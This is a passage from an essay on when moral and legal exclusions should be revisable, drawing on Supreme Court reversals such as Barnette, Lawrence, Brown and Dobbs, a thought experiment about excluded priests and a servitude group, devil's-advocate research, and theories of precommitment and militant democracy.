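In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the majority kept *Roe*'s central rule after finding that it was workable, that a generation of women had planned their lives around it, and that neither later law nor new facts had undermined it. It held that judges need a special reason to overrule a case, beyond thinking it wrong. It also argued that giving way to political pressure on such a divisive question would damage the Court's legitimacy. This last argument is awkward because, under it, demands for a correction become a reason not to make one, so an excluded group that campaigned for decades might have a worse chance of getting one than a group that kept quiet.

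In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), five justices overruled both *Roe* and *Casey*. They weighed the nature of the earlier error, the quality of the reasoning, whether the rule was workable, its effect on other areas of law, and how much people had relied on it. They criticized the *Casey* majority for skipping the main question, whether the Constitution protects abortion. They counted only concrete reliance, as in property and contract cases, and not the broader ways women had planned their lives around the rule.

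So under *Casey*, judges mostly ask what has changed since the old decision, while *Dobbs* gives much more weight to how bad the decision was originally. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy concludes that much of the debate in *Dobbs* depends on how bad one thinks *Roe* was. If that is right, the test does little to restrain judges who are already confident that a decision was bad. Good Morning America's *After Roe ruling, is 'stare decisis' dead?* reports an analysis by Gentithes, who found that as the Court's membership changed, "poor reasoning" was constantly used to justify trying to overturn its decisions. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that the Court has never given a full list of factors or explained how it weighs them, so its reversals are hard to predict.

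They are also rare. The Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* compares the Library of Congress's official table of overruled decisions with a database of all the Court's rulings. From the Court's founding to its 2024 term, 236 of 29,202 rulings (about 0.8%) overturned an earlier decision. In the last 20 of those terms, 21 of 1,471 did (1.4%). The overturned decisions had stood for 29 years on average, though 71 lasted a decade or less and ten lasted at least a century. The count is slightly uncertain because the Court sometimes overrules a case without saying so, as the Constitution Annotated's *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014) notes.

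These percentages make precedents look safer than they are, since in most of the 29,202 cases probably nobody asked the Court to overrule anything. A precedent can also lose most of its force before the Court overrules it. In June 2026 the Court overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that let Congress protect the heads of some independent agencies from dismissal. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) explains that the justices had already narrowed it repeatedly.

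### Two condemnations that the Court reversed

In *Minersville School District v. Gobitis* (1940), the Supreme Court let a school expel two children for refusing to salute the American flag. They were Jehovah's Witnesses, who regard the salute as worship of an image. Justice Felix Frankfurter argued for the majority that a free society depends on a feeling of unity, which the flag symbolises. Only one justice dissented.

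The ruling encouraged others to do the same. West Virginia's board of education adopted a compulsory salute in 1942, in a resolution that borrowed heavily from Frankfurter's opinion. As the Court described in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), schools expelled children who refused and would not readmit them until they complied. Their parents faced fines of up to $50 and 30 days in jail, and officials threatened to send the children to reformatories.

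In *Barnette* the Court overruled *Gobitis* by six votes to three. The majority consisted of the original dissenter, two new justices, and three justices who had changed their minds. Both the new votes and the changed ones were needed to win. After *Gobitis*, mobs had attacked Jehovah's Witnesses and many newspapers had criticised the decision. But the country was now at war, so the argument from national unity was, if anything, stronger than before.

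The main change was in the argument. Frankfurter had treated the children as believers asking for an exemption from a general rule. Justice Robert Jackson instead asked whether the government may force anyone to declare a belief, and decided that it may not. *Barnette* fits badly with the test in *Casey*, since the salute requirement was workable and three years had brought few new facts. The *Dobbs* majority made a similar point, that nothing had changed before *Barnette* except the justices' recognition of a serious mistake. If overruling always required new facts, the children would have stayed out of school.

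The second reversal took longer. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the Court voted five to four to uphold a Georgia law under which two men could go to prison for having sex at home. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), it struck down a similar Texas law. Five justices voted to overrule *Bowers*. A sixth, Sandra Day O'Connor, thought the Texas law violated equal protection but did not join them in overruling *Bowers*.

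By then six of the nine justices of 1986 had left. One of them, Lewis Powell, whose vote had decided *Bowers*, said in retirement that he had probably made a mistake. The number of states with such laws had fallen from 25 to 13, and the public had become more tolerant. Historians had also shown that the *Bowers* majority overstated how long American law had singled out homosexual conduct. Prosecutions were rare, but for 17 more years the laws gave employers and family courts a reason to treat gay people as criminals.

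### Slow correction and withdrawn protection

*Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) shows how much worse the delay can be. The Court upheld a Louisiana law that required separate railway carriages for Black and white passengers. The majority argued that if Black people felt the law marked them as inferior, that was only because they chose to see it that way. The Court rejected this reasoning 58 years later in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which ended legal segregation in public schools.

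The majority in *Casey* treated *Brown* as a proper response to a changed understanding of the facts, since by 1954 it was clear that segregation stigmatised people. But it also thought *Plessy* was wrong the day it was decided, as Justice John Harlan had said in his dissent. Black Americans knew what segregation meant throughout the 58 years between *Plessy* and *Brown*, and the change was mainly in whom the judges were willing to believe. Reviewers who are allowed to wait for new facts may therefore take a very long time to recognise facts that other people already know.

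A court that can correct a mistake can also withdraw a protection, as happened in *Dobbs*. The ruling ended a constitutional right to abortion that women had held for 49 years and returned the question to legislatures. In a passage quoted in the National Women's Law Center's *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the dissenting justices attributed the change solely to the Court's new members. To opponents of abortion, the ruling corrected a mistake, as *Brown* had, and let states protect the unborn.

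| Reversal | Years | Judges | Arguments and facts | Public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gobitis* to *Barnette* | 3 | Two new, three changed their minds | New argument, few new facts | Newspapers critical of *Gobitis* |
| *Bowers* to *Lawrence* | 17 | Six new | Better history, later rulings on liberty | More tolerant |
| *Plessy* to *Brown* | 58 | All new | Judges accepted that segregation stigmatised people | Sharply divided |
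| *Roe* to *Dobbs* | 49 | All new | Different reading of the Constitution and its history | Most people wanted to keep *Roe* |

New judges played a part in all four reversals, so their arrival does not show whether a reversal is a correction or a mistake. A safeguard that let reviewers extend protection easily but withdraw it only with difficulty would require people to agree first on whose protection counts, which is part of what they disagree about in the case of abortion. The servitude group would also say that lifting its exclusion extends freedom, although the servants' children would lose theirs.

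### A threshold for moral verdicts

Like the courts, the founders could keep the existing verdict by default, state what it would take to change it, and give their reasons in writing.

The earlier figures for the priests suggest how high the threshold should be. Wrongly excluding them causes a loss of 300, and wrongly including them a loss of 100. Let q be the probability that the exclusion is wrong, and c the loss from disruption if reviewers lift it. Keeping the exclusion then has an expected loss of 300q, and lifting it has an expected loss of 100(1 − q) + c. The reviewers should lift it if

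q > (100 + c) / 400

If the change causes no disruption, the threshold is 25%, which matches the burden of proof suggested for the priests' appeal. It rises to 35% if c is 40, and to 50% if c is 100. Suppose "clearly wrong" means at least 90% likely to be wrong. Disruption alone would justify that standard only if c were 260, nearly as large as the loss from wrongful exclusion. A standard that high would need further support, such as the danger of repeated reversals or doubts about the present reviewers' judgment.

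Reviewers would need to be much more confident to overrule the condemnation of servitude itself, because a mistake would harm so many children. If wrongly including servitude caused a loss of 10,000, they would have to be at least 97% sure that the exclusion was wrong, even without any disruption.

Reviewers also need a lower threshold for hearing a case than for overruling a condemnation. The UK Supreme Court hears an appeal if it raises an arguable point of law of general public importance, and three judges usually decide this from written submissions. The founders could similarly grant a hearing to anyone with a serious new argument, or with evidence against one of the reasons for the exclusion, but not merely because the reviewers have changed.

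This works only if the founders write their reasons down. The *Plessy* majority may not have believed its own claim that segregation carried no stigma, but it put the claim in writing, so later judges could show it was false. The founders might record, for example, that they exclude servitude because children raised to serve cannot leave in practice and suffer as a result. Later reviewers could then check both claims.

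A condemnation may still be right even if one of the reasons for it fails. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court kept an earlier ruling about the state's duty to investigate a 1989 killing but replaced part of the reasoning. Burrows, who sat in the case, argues that this does not count as overruling. Reviewers could likewise reject a religious argument against servitude and keep the exclusion for better reasons.

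Reviewers don't always need to overrule a verdict to correct its effects. Judges can "distinguish" an earlier case, leaving it in force but showing that the new case differs in an important way. If the priests' children can leave, reviewers could admit the priests without weakening the ban on inherited servitude. The most likely mistake is putting a boundary in the wrong place, so reviewers could probably make most corrections this way. But the servitude group could ask for one small exception after another until little of the ban was left, much as the Supreme Court narrowed *Humphrey's Executor* before overruling it.

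### Does it do harm to leave the condemnation of slavery open?

Jackson's opinion in *Barnette* is a good model. He wrote that no official may dictate what people must believe in politics or religion, and that if any circumstances permit an exception, "they do not now occur to us." This states the principle firmly without ruling out that someone might later find an exception. The founders could word their condemnation of inherited servitude the same way.

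The American ban on slavery is open to revision. Americans could repeal the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865, by the usual amendment procedure, but nobody seriously tries to. Revision can also make the ban stricter. The amendment still permits involuntary servitude as a punishment for crime, but in 2018 Colorado's voters removed a similar exception from their state constitution.

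Leaving the question open could still do harm. Descendants of slaves might find it insulting if officials held a hearing every 20 years on whether slavery was wrong. The servitude group might also keep recruiting in the hope of eventual success. Both problems are much smaller if reviewers hold a hearing only when somebody has a new argument, and otherwise record that nobody has offered one.

A less obvious problem with frequent appeals is that small risks add up over very long periods. Suppose nobody expects the threshold for lifting the ban to be met, and each hearing has only a one in 10,000 chance of lifting the ban by mistake. Over ten hearings, the total risk is about 0.1%. But with a hearing every 20 years for a million years, there would be 50,000 hearings, and the chance of at least one wrongful reversal would be about 99%.

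One remedy is to lift the ban only if two successive panels, 20 years apart, both find it clearly wrong. If their errors are independent, the risk over a million years falls to about 0.05%. The true figure would be higher, because the same propaganda could mislead both panels. The rule would also delay a justified reversal by 20 years, but that is a small drawback when the alternative might be to let people be born into servitude by mistake.

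### Where courts are a poor model

Judges who disagree about what the law requires still argue from the same constitution, statutes and earlier cases. The founders and the servitude group share no such texts, and each side might sincerely find the other's verdict clearly wrong. The founders can partly compensate by agreeing in advance on what evidence would count. This should work fairly well for factual questions, such as whether children can really leave, but it won't help much if the group accepts all the facts and still wants servitude.

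Courts also wait for somebody to bring a case, and a group that has died out cannot bring one.

The founders' mistakes may also be harder for others to correct. Parliament can change the law if the UK Supreme Court gets it wrong, but Brandeis thought the US Supreme Court should be more willing to overrule its constitutional decisions because legislatures can hardly ever correct them. If only the reviewers can lift an exclusion, they should likewise be more willing than an ordinary court to admit mistakes.

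The most serious difference concerns reliance. Southern states spent 58 years building separate schools in reliance on *Plessy*, and slaveholders had earlier invested fortunes in enslaved people. If reviewers had to protect all such expectations, an injustice would become harder to correct the longer it lasted. The *Casey* majority counted only reasonable reliance. The founders could make reliance on the priests' exclusion unreasonable by announcing at the start that it might end and by refusing to let anyone settle permanently on the disputed land.

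Reviewers should give full weight to how much the people a ban protects have come to rely on it. A woman who escapes servitude and raises her children in the settlement has built her life around the ban. If reviewers lifted it and her family fell back under the masters' power, she would lose far more than a farmer who had to give up the priests' land.

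## Who speaks for values that have been shut out?

Even if the rules allow a review, somebody has to argue that the exclusion was wrong. An exclusion is self-entrenching if it gradually removes the people and evidence that could overturn it. This can happen without anyone intending it or breaking a rule.

### How a revisable exclusion becomes permanent

Suppose the founders refuse the hereditary priests a share and a vote, and promise to review the decision after two centuries. The priests may still preach and publish, but politicians soon stop mentioning them because doing so wins no votes. The priests have no land to live from and can't afford schools, so their children go to ordinary ones, where they learn why the founders refused. Suppose also that 10,000 people hold the faith at first, that believers have just enough children to replace themselves, and that half of those children keep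 the faith. After eight generations, about 39 believers are left. If good schools of their own kept 90% of the children in the faith, there would be about 4,300.

Meanwhile the priests' books go out of print, and the rites, which children learned by watching their parents, disappear. The reviewers grew up under the exclusion and have read histories by its supporters. They find that almost nobody wants the priests' society and conclude that the founders were right.

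That conclusion is a mistake, and we can use Bayes' rule to estimate its size. The founders were 80% sure that the faith should be excluded, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose a faith that deserved exclusion had a 95% chance of dying out by now, and one that didn't had only a 30% chance if it competed on fair terms. The faith's disappearance would then multiply the odds by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, and the reviewers should be 93% sure. But without schools or speakers, even a faith that didn't deserve exclusion might have had a 90% chance of dying out. The odds then hardly change, and the reviewers should be only 81% sure. If they wrongly settle on 93%, and the next panel starts from there and counts the same disappearance again, it will be 98% sure with no new evidence.

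*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) distinguishes formal entrenchment, such as a law that declares itself unrepealable, from functional entrenchment, which makes change harder without altering the rules for making it. For example, a legislature that wants to keep bicycles out of a park could replace the concrete paths with gravel. The paper describes three common methods: strengthening allies or weakening opponents, changing who belongs to the political community, and moving the decision to somebody more sympathetic. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republican legislature used the first method when it restricted public-sector unions, which mostly supported Democrats, and exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. All three happen to the priests, who lose their money and shrink in number while the decision passes to people who have never met them.

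A healthy democracy does not prevent this. Levinson and Sachs imagine that Ohio's Republicans stop poor people from voting. The Democrats lose at first, then move their platform towards the wealthier voters who remain, and soon the two parties compete on equal terms again. But the policies that poor voters wanted do not come back. Likewise, the settlement could have fair elections and a lively press for two centuries without anyone in either mentioning the priests.

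They also doubt that anyone can draw a clear line between functional entrenchment and ordinary politics. Social Security in America created a powerful group of pensioners who defend it, and many people think that is fine. A ban on inherited servitude would also build its own support, since the people it kept free would vote to keep it. So an exclusion may be right even though it strengthens its own supporters, but reviewers shouldn't treat their support as independent evidence that it is right.

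### Groups that the political process ignores

American judges have met a similar problem. Stone (1938), in *United States v. Carolene Products Co.*, upheld a federal ban on interstate shipments of skimmed milk mixed with coconut oil. He held that courts should presume that legislators have a rational basis for ordinary commercial laws. A milk company that dislikes such a law can still lobby for its repeal.

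In the opinion's fourth footnote, Stone mentioned two situations in which courts might need to review laws more closely. One is a law that restricts the political processes that normally get bad laws repealed, such as voting, publishing and organising. The other is prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities", which may stop those processes from protecting them. He expressly left both questions open, although the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Carolene Products Footnote Four* says he indicated that courts would apply stricter review. Linzer writes in *The Carolene Products Footnote and the Preferred Position of Individual Rights* that early readers took the footnote to mean that personal rights rank above economic ones.

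The legal scholar John Hart Ely developed the footnote into a theory in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He thought judges should mostly leave the choice of values to elected legislatures, but step in when those in power block the channels of political change or when a majority keeps disadvantaging a minority out of hostility. Lawyers call this representation-reinforcing review. It would suit founders who disagree about values, because a judge could restore the priests' votes or schools without deciding whether a hereditary priesthood is good.

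The approach would get the priests a hearing, but not necessarily a share. It also requires judges to tell prejudice from justified disapproval. Ely pointed out that burglars are an unpopular minority too, and nobody thinks laws against burglary need special scrutiny. The founders will compare the servitude group to burglars, the group will compare itself to a persecuted religion, and a judge can't choose between them without some view about servitude.

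Bruce Ackerman argued in *Beyond Carolene Products* (1985) that discrete and insular minorities are often fairly good at organising, because their members know and live near each other, while scattered people whom nobody can identify do worse. The priests would start out as a close-knit group but become scattered and hard to identify as their villages emptied. A court would have to act in the first few decades to help them, so a single review after two centuries would come far too late.

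### What hostile records preserve

The case of the Cathars gives some idea of the evidence later reviewers might have. The Cathars were religious dissenters in southern France and northern Italy who, on the usual account, believed that an evil power had made the material world. A crusade against them began in 1209, and inquisitors pursued the survivors into the fourteenth century. A theological treatise and a few rituals survive, but most of the evidence comes from their persecutors. Inquisitors questioned frightened people, often from set lists of questions, and clerks translated the answers into Latin.

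Some historians, including R. I. Moore, now doubt that an organised Cathar church with a common doctrine ever existed. They suspect that the inquisitors found one because they expected to. Other historians defend the traditional picture. Reviewers can't judge whether a group's exclusion was right if they can't establish what the group believed. But hostile records can be detailed. Bishop Jacques Fournier questioned the villagers of Montaillou so patiently that historians know a good deal about their love affairs, sheep and views on the afterlife.

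Manichaeism shows how much of a lost religion's own writing can be recovered by luck. Mani founded the religion in third-century Mesopotamia, and it spread as far as North Africa and China before persecution and competition from other faiths ended it. For centuries, Western scholars knew it mainly through its opponents, most importantly Augustine, who had followed it for about nine years before he became a Christian bishop and wrote against it. In the early twentieth century, expeditions to Turfan in Central Asia brought back large numbers of Manichaean fragments. Coptic books of hymns, sermons and teachings turned up in Egypt around 1929. Scholars later deciphered a tiny Greek book about Mani's life, now in Cologne, and archaeologists found letters between ordinary believers in the Egyptian village of Kellis.

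These finds let scholars read the Manichaeans' own words and correct mistakes about them. The Cologne book, for instance, describes Mani growing up in a baptising sect with Jewish and Christian roots, which changed many scholars' view of where his religion came from. But no Manichaeans are left to explain obscure passages or answer Augustine's criticisms. If people later decided that the religion had deserved a share of the world, there would be nobody to give it to. Even the books survived mainly because they lay in dry places, which isn't a reliable way to preserve a record.

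Both groups suffered far worse than being refused land, so an exclusion would probably be less destructive than what happened to them. An exclusion could still do the same damage more slowly if believers couldn't support themselves.

### The devil's advocate before and after 1983

If no believers are left, the founders could appoint someone to argue their case. The best-known model is the Catholic Church's promoter of the faith, or "devil's advocate", who argued against making people saints. Gray (2015), in *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith in Causes of Beatification*, dates the first permanent holder to 1631. Under the old law, the process resembled a trial in which the promoter wrote objections and the candidate's advocate had to answer them. The promoter could intervene at every stage, even in front of the pope, but he could never praise any part of the case or vote in favour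 of it.

*Divinus Perfectionis Magister* (John Paul II, 1983) simplified the procedure, as bishops had long wanted. The promoter now chairs the meeting of theologians who assess the candidate, and votes with them. He also reports on that meeting and attends the later meeting of cardinals and bishops as a non-voting expert. Gray points out that the promoter can now vote for the candidate, and that nobody at either meeting has the specific duty to argue against the candidate. If the earlier experts were unanimously in favour, the cardinals might receive only favourable opinions.

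A Spanish priest quoted by Catholic World Report thinks the idea of the office has not changed. He has a point, since the promoter still lists difficult questions for the theologians to discuss. But an official who may agree with everyone else is under much less pressure to look for objections. It is hard to say whether this has produced undeserving saints. John Paul II canonised far more people than his predecessors, but he wanted more saints, and the reform also removed many other hurdles.

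The reform kept the office's title but changed its duties, and an advocate for the priests could lose his purpose in the same way. The founders should therefore write his duty to argue one side into the rules and give him no vote on the result.

### Does it matter whether the advocate means it?

The devil's advocate did not have to believe his objections. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth thinks this is a serious weakness and describes two experiments on it in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

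In the first, groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation, choosing among eight bands that ran from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Everyone started below $150,000. Each participant saw arguments that appeared to come from the other three but had been programmed in advance. In some groups, all three agreed with her. In others, one argued for a large sum, either as his own opinion or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases.

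Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts. Those who had faced an apparently sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides fairly evenly. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the view they already held, and he seemed to have helped them convince themselves of it.

The second experiment (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*) tested whether a better devil's advocate would help. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and in each group an accomplice typed the same dissenting comments. She was either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with what she was arguing, or one known to believe it. The participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Only the sincere dissenter led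 them to produce more solutions and more creative ones. The three kinds of devil's advocate did equally badly, so even a known believer lost her effect once the experimenter had asked her to play the part.

The "sincere" dissenters were also following a script. The experiments varied whether participants thought the dissenter had chosen to disagree with them. This is encouraging for excluded groups, because believers who come forward on their own may make reviewers think harder even if their arguments are no better than a lawyer's. The founders would also need to know whether this effect holds when the state pays a believer who would have spoken anyway, which is less clear because Nemeth did not test it.

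Other experiments are more favourable to the appointed advocate. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) studied groups of three that had to divide money between two options over several rounds, a task in which people tend to keep backing a losing choice. A devil's advocate reduced this tendency in groups whose members had disagreed at the start. Real disagreement also helped groups in Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues' *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (2006), where each member had different information and the group could find the best option only by sharing it. Groups whose members had disagreed beforehand found the best option more often, even when no member had started with the right answer.

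These results suggest that an appointed advocate works best alongside real dissenters. An advocate is therefore likely to help least when an exclusion entrenches itself, because the reviewers who are left all agree.

But these were short tasks with little at stake, and none tested whether people would reconsider a moral conviction. The experimental devil's advocates also lacked most of what made the Catholic office useful. They could not search for evidence, and nobody had to answer them in writing. In *The Devil's Advocate's Advocate*, Callard thinks that someone who stands apart from the group's consensus is well placed to find information that nobody has shared, but that people in this role often go too far without an office's rules to restrain them. An appointed advocate for the priests might therefore change few minds at the time and still leave a record that a later panel could use.

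### Keeping a case alive

The simplest remedy is an archive. The priests could write their own account of their faith, answer the founders' objections and record their rites, and several independent bodies could keep copies. The founders should add how sure they were and why. A panel that knew they were only 80% sure, and knew their reasons, would be less likely to mistake two centuries of silence for agreement. But an archive can't respond to new arguments, and it stays readable only if people keep learning its language.

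A small community that still lives by an excluded value can speak for it. Japan's hidden Christians kept their faith for more than two centuries under a ban, mostly without priests, and made themselves known to a French missionary in 1865. By then their prayers and rites had changed so much that some never rejoined the Catholic Church, but they could still say what they believed. Likewise, the hereditary priests could have a few villages and a school, provided every child may leave. Reviewers could then see how the children fared.

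The servitude group can't have the kind of village it wants, because that would require servants' children. Its members could choose to live as masters and servants, which would preserve the arguments and some of the customs. In principle, the founders could also use the methods that make lock-in possible to store AI systems that hold a view exactly, but those systems could be used to entrench the view as well as to argue for it.

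While the excluded view still has believers, the founders should let them choose their own advocate, paid from a fund that the exclusion's supporters do not control. Once nobody holds the view, the founders could give a public office the standing to appeal on its behalf. The office should have to bring a new argument, like any other repeat appellant. The servants' children also need a representative at the same hearing, because they are the doctrine's likely victims.

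Finally, some of the reviewers could come from places that never adopted the exclusion. These reviewers would at least not have learned its justification at school. This works only if such places exist, which is a reason not to impose the same exclusion everywhere at once. Outsiders may also know little about the priests or want the land for themselves, so a mixed panel seems safer than one made up only of outsiders.

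### The danger of keeping an abhorrent view alive

A community that can explain its view to reviewers can also explain it to teenagers who might join. If the founders fund the servitude group's schools and speakers and the group grows, the founders will have paid for the harm they wanted to prevent.

How much this matters depends on the view. In the earlier example, reflection had a 50% chance of finding the truth about the priests, which reduced the expected loss from 60 to 30. Suppose that chance falls to 10% without living advocates, making the expected loss 54. Keeping a community alive then reduces the expected loss by 24. If it also gives the priests some chance of taking a share whatever the reviewers decide, each percentage point of that chance adds 0.5 to the loss, so the founders could accept a chance of up to 48% before the added loss exceeded the reduction.

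The founders are 99% sure about servitude, however, so the same improvement in the chance of finding the truth saves only 1.2. If wrongly including servitude causes a loss of 10,000, they should fund a living community only if it raises the chance of a revival by less than about one in 8,000. I doubt anyone could promise that. An archive and an appointed advocate carry much less risk, and are probably enough for servitude.

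The idea of servitude also needs less help to survive. People have invented slavery independently many times, so destroying the group's books would protect few children, and keeping them would give a future slaveholder little that he couldn't think of himself. Nobody could reinvent the priests' rites, however, once they were gone.

The founders might still want to restrict who reads the servitude group's recruiting material. But whoever controls access also controls what the reviewers see, and restricting a bad book can make it more attractive. Germany found a reasonable compromise for Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Bavaria held the copyright and refused to allow new German editions until it expired at the end of 2015. Historians in Munich then published the text with thousands of critical notes, so that readers see the claims and the answers on the same page. The founders are much less sure of their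 judgment about the priests' books, so the priests should write some of the notes for those.

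## Should the power to revise be protected from revision?

An archive, an advocate or a promised hearing helps the priests only while later majorities keep it. A majority that tired of the hearings could abolish them by an ordinary vote. The founders might therefore protect the rules on review from ordinary votes. But that would be a permanent decision too, made with the same limited knowledge that led them to want reviews.

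### Ulysses and his crew

The usual defence of such rules draws on a story from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast, plug their ears and ignore him if he begs for release. This is precommitment, which means restricting one's later choices to guard against foreseeable error or temptation. The social theorist Jon Elster made the story the standard example in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979).

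Elster's later essay *Ulises revisitado* describes a modern case. Patients at a cocaine clinic in Denver could write a letter confessing to their drug use and leave it with the staff, who would post it if a random test found cocaine. One doctor addressed his letter to the state board of medical examiners and asked it to revoke his licence.

Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew know whether to trust the Ulysses who ordered them to tie him to the mast or the one who later begs to be released. In Homer this is easy, because everyone knows what the Sirens' song does to people. The question is much harder if founders forbid servitude and their descendants vote two centuries later to allow it. The descendants may have fallen for propaganda, or they may have learned something, and the founders can't settle which by declaring their own judgment the sound one.

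Elster came to think he had taken the comparison with constitutions too seriously. He quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip, who said that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster finds this extreme but probably closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are mainly acts of self-restraint. In 1789, for example, Louis XVI massed troops around the French constituent assembly. The assembly, without involving the king, then wrote a rule into the constitution of 1791 that barred him from bringing regiments within about 59 kilometres of the legislature unless it gave permission.

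A majority can also bind its successors for its own advantage. Elster imagines that 51% of a constituent assembly favour strong property rights but expect to lose their majority soon. They write the rights into the constitution by a simple majority and require 67% to remove them.

He also doubts that a constitution can bind a society as tightly as the ropes bound Ulysses. A man who inherits money can keep himself from spending it by putting it in a deposit that he can't cash for a year, because the bank is outside his control. Few outside bodies can bind a society in this way, though the International Monetary Fund is an example. Founders who divided all future resources would have no outside body to bind them, unless they built the kind of AI-run institution that could make lock-in possible. Binding people too tightly may also backfire. Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped draft the French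 constitution of 1848, thought it safer to make orderly change easy, and compared the French to lunatics whom restraint might enrage.

Elster still accepts that some constitution-makers bind themselves. Hungary's assembly did so in 1989–90 when it created a court that could strike down parliament's laws. By this standard, the neighbours' promise not to take the priests' land is real precommitment, because the neighbours themselves may be tempted to take it. The ban on inherited servitude mostly restrains people who never wanted it. The founders therefore can't justify the ban as self-control and have to defend it as protection for the children.

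### When people disagree about justice

Jeremy Waldron, the critic of strong judicial review, also attacks the comparison with Ulysses in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998). The first of his two main objections, as Kis explains in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), is that Ulysses expects to lose his reason, whereas a later majority that rejects the founders' view of justice may be just as calm and well informed as they were. In that case, there is no reason to treat the founders' view as what the people really want.

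The second objection is that the crew carry out an exact order, while judges have to interpret abstract principles. In one of Waldron's examples, a drinker gives a friend his car keys and tells him not to return them. If the drinker's child then falls ill and nobody sober can drive, the friend has to use his own judgment, and the drinker no longer controls the result.

Waldron doesn't deny that whole societies can panic. But panics are short, so he thinks a compulsory delay would deal with them and still leave the final decision to a majority.

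Waldron's argument depends on the disagreement being reasonable. Estlund points out that Waldron can't let crazy or vicious objections count as vetoes. Someone then has to decide whether a defence of inherited servitude is reasonable or vicious, which is most of what the founders were already trying to decide.

Stephen Holmes defends fixed rules in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). His main argument is that a group can't decide anything together until it has agreed on a procedure, and will never finish if that procedure is always open to dispute. He compares constitutional rules to grammar, which limits how people combine words but lets them say things they otherwise couldn't. Waldron replies that adopting a procedure isn't precommitment, because it doesn't rule out any particular result.

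Kis thinks the gap is smaller than this suggests. Some procedures are more likely than others to produce good decisions, so perfectly rational people who disagree may have reason to bind themselves to a better procedure. He adds that Waldron's objections would also count against elected legislatures, which Waldron supports, since representatives often disagree with citizens and follow their own judgment.

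Holmes's argument gives the founders a good reason to fix who reviews an exclusion and how they vote, but much less reason to fix what the reviewers conclude. It shows that a procedure should be stable, not that it should last forever.

### The decision that people can't take back

Waldron also argues that voting for a constitutional right doesn't make the right democratic, because people could vote for undemocratic policies too. In the extreme case, a majority could vote to end voting. González-Ricoy (2013), in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, replies to Waldron by setting out further conditions that constitutional rights must meet.

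The Dutch constitutional lawyer George van den Bergh considered this case in his inaugural lecture of 1936, when hostility to democracy was widespread in Europe. Rijpkema (2015), in *Weerbare democratie* ("Militant Democracy"), develops his answer into a theory of democracy as self-correction. The argument has three steps:

1. In a democracy, people make decisions, live with the consequences and change the decisions that turn out badly.
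2. The decision to abolish democracy destroys the means of changing any decision, so people can't peacefully reverse it.
3. A democracy may therefore resist that one decision, even if a majority wants it.

Rijpkema thinks self-correction needs regular free elections, real competition between parties, and free speech. He would allow a ban on a party that threatens any of these, but only once the danger is greater than the harm a ban does to democracy. He rejects a broader reading of Van den Bergh, under which parties would also have to endorse principles such as equality and freedom of religion. He prefers a narrow test because it is harder to abuse. The Loop's *Democratising militant democracy?* describes the general strategy as protecting an essential minimum and leaving everything else to politics.

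This appeals to founders who disagree about values, since they can adopt it without agreeing on what makes a society good. But the second step is somewhat overstated. Spain returned to democracy largely peacefully after Franco died in 1975. Spaniards had waited nearly four decades, though, so it is still reasonable to treat the loss of democracy as unusually hard to correct.

A bigger problem is that other decisions may be just as hard to correct. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, permanently giving one away may be as irreversible as abolishing elections. A permanent exclusion also prevents later people from making that decision themselves. Founders who accept Van den Bergh's reasoning should therefore distrust permanent grants and exclusions, including their own.

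### Cruel practices and lifelong vows

The servitude group will respect everyone else's votes and speech. If the criterion protects only the settlement's common institutions, the founders have no grounds to exclude the group. The founders could debate servitude freely every year while children continued to be born into it.

A broader reading is possible. Rijpkema traces part of the theory to James Mill, who thought that when people govern themselves, the rulers and the ruled have the same interests. The servants' children would suffer from decisions they had no power to change, so the group's land would lack this kind of self-correction. On this reading, the group fails the test if the founders count the children among the people who govern themselves.

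Even the broader reading doesn't rule out every cruelty. A society could hold free elections, keep a lively press and still vote every time to torture animals for entertainment. Animals can't vote, and the voters remain able to change the policy. Founders who want to forbid this need a separate principle that protects victims, which they will have to defend as a moral judgment. The self-correction criterion is more useful for deciding which rules to protect from revision than for deciding which values to exclude.

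The criterion gives no reason to exclude harmless groups, such as a peaceful religious order that asks its members to vow lifelong obedience and never to question its rule. Descartes avoided promises of that kind, but an adult who makes one gives up only her own freedom to reconsider. The settlement keeps its elections, parties and newspapers.

That changes if the order wants a galaxy under a charter that nobody living there may ever amend. The founders' grandchildren would be born under a vow that only the founders chose. The settlement could let the order have the galaxy if every child may leave and may decline the vow as an adult. The order might rightly reply that this rules out the lasting community it hoped to build, but otherwise its first members would be making the vow for everyone who comes after them.

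### Can a rule protect itself?

Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law is the best-known eternity clause, a provision that forbids certain amendments. It protects the division of the country into states, the states' part in making federal laws, and the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. Parliament can still change individual basic rights if it respects those principles. Elster notes that the Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment even if parliament followed the correct procedure.

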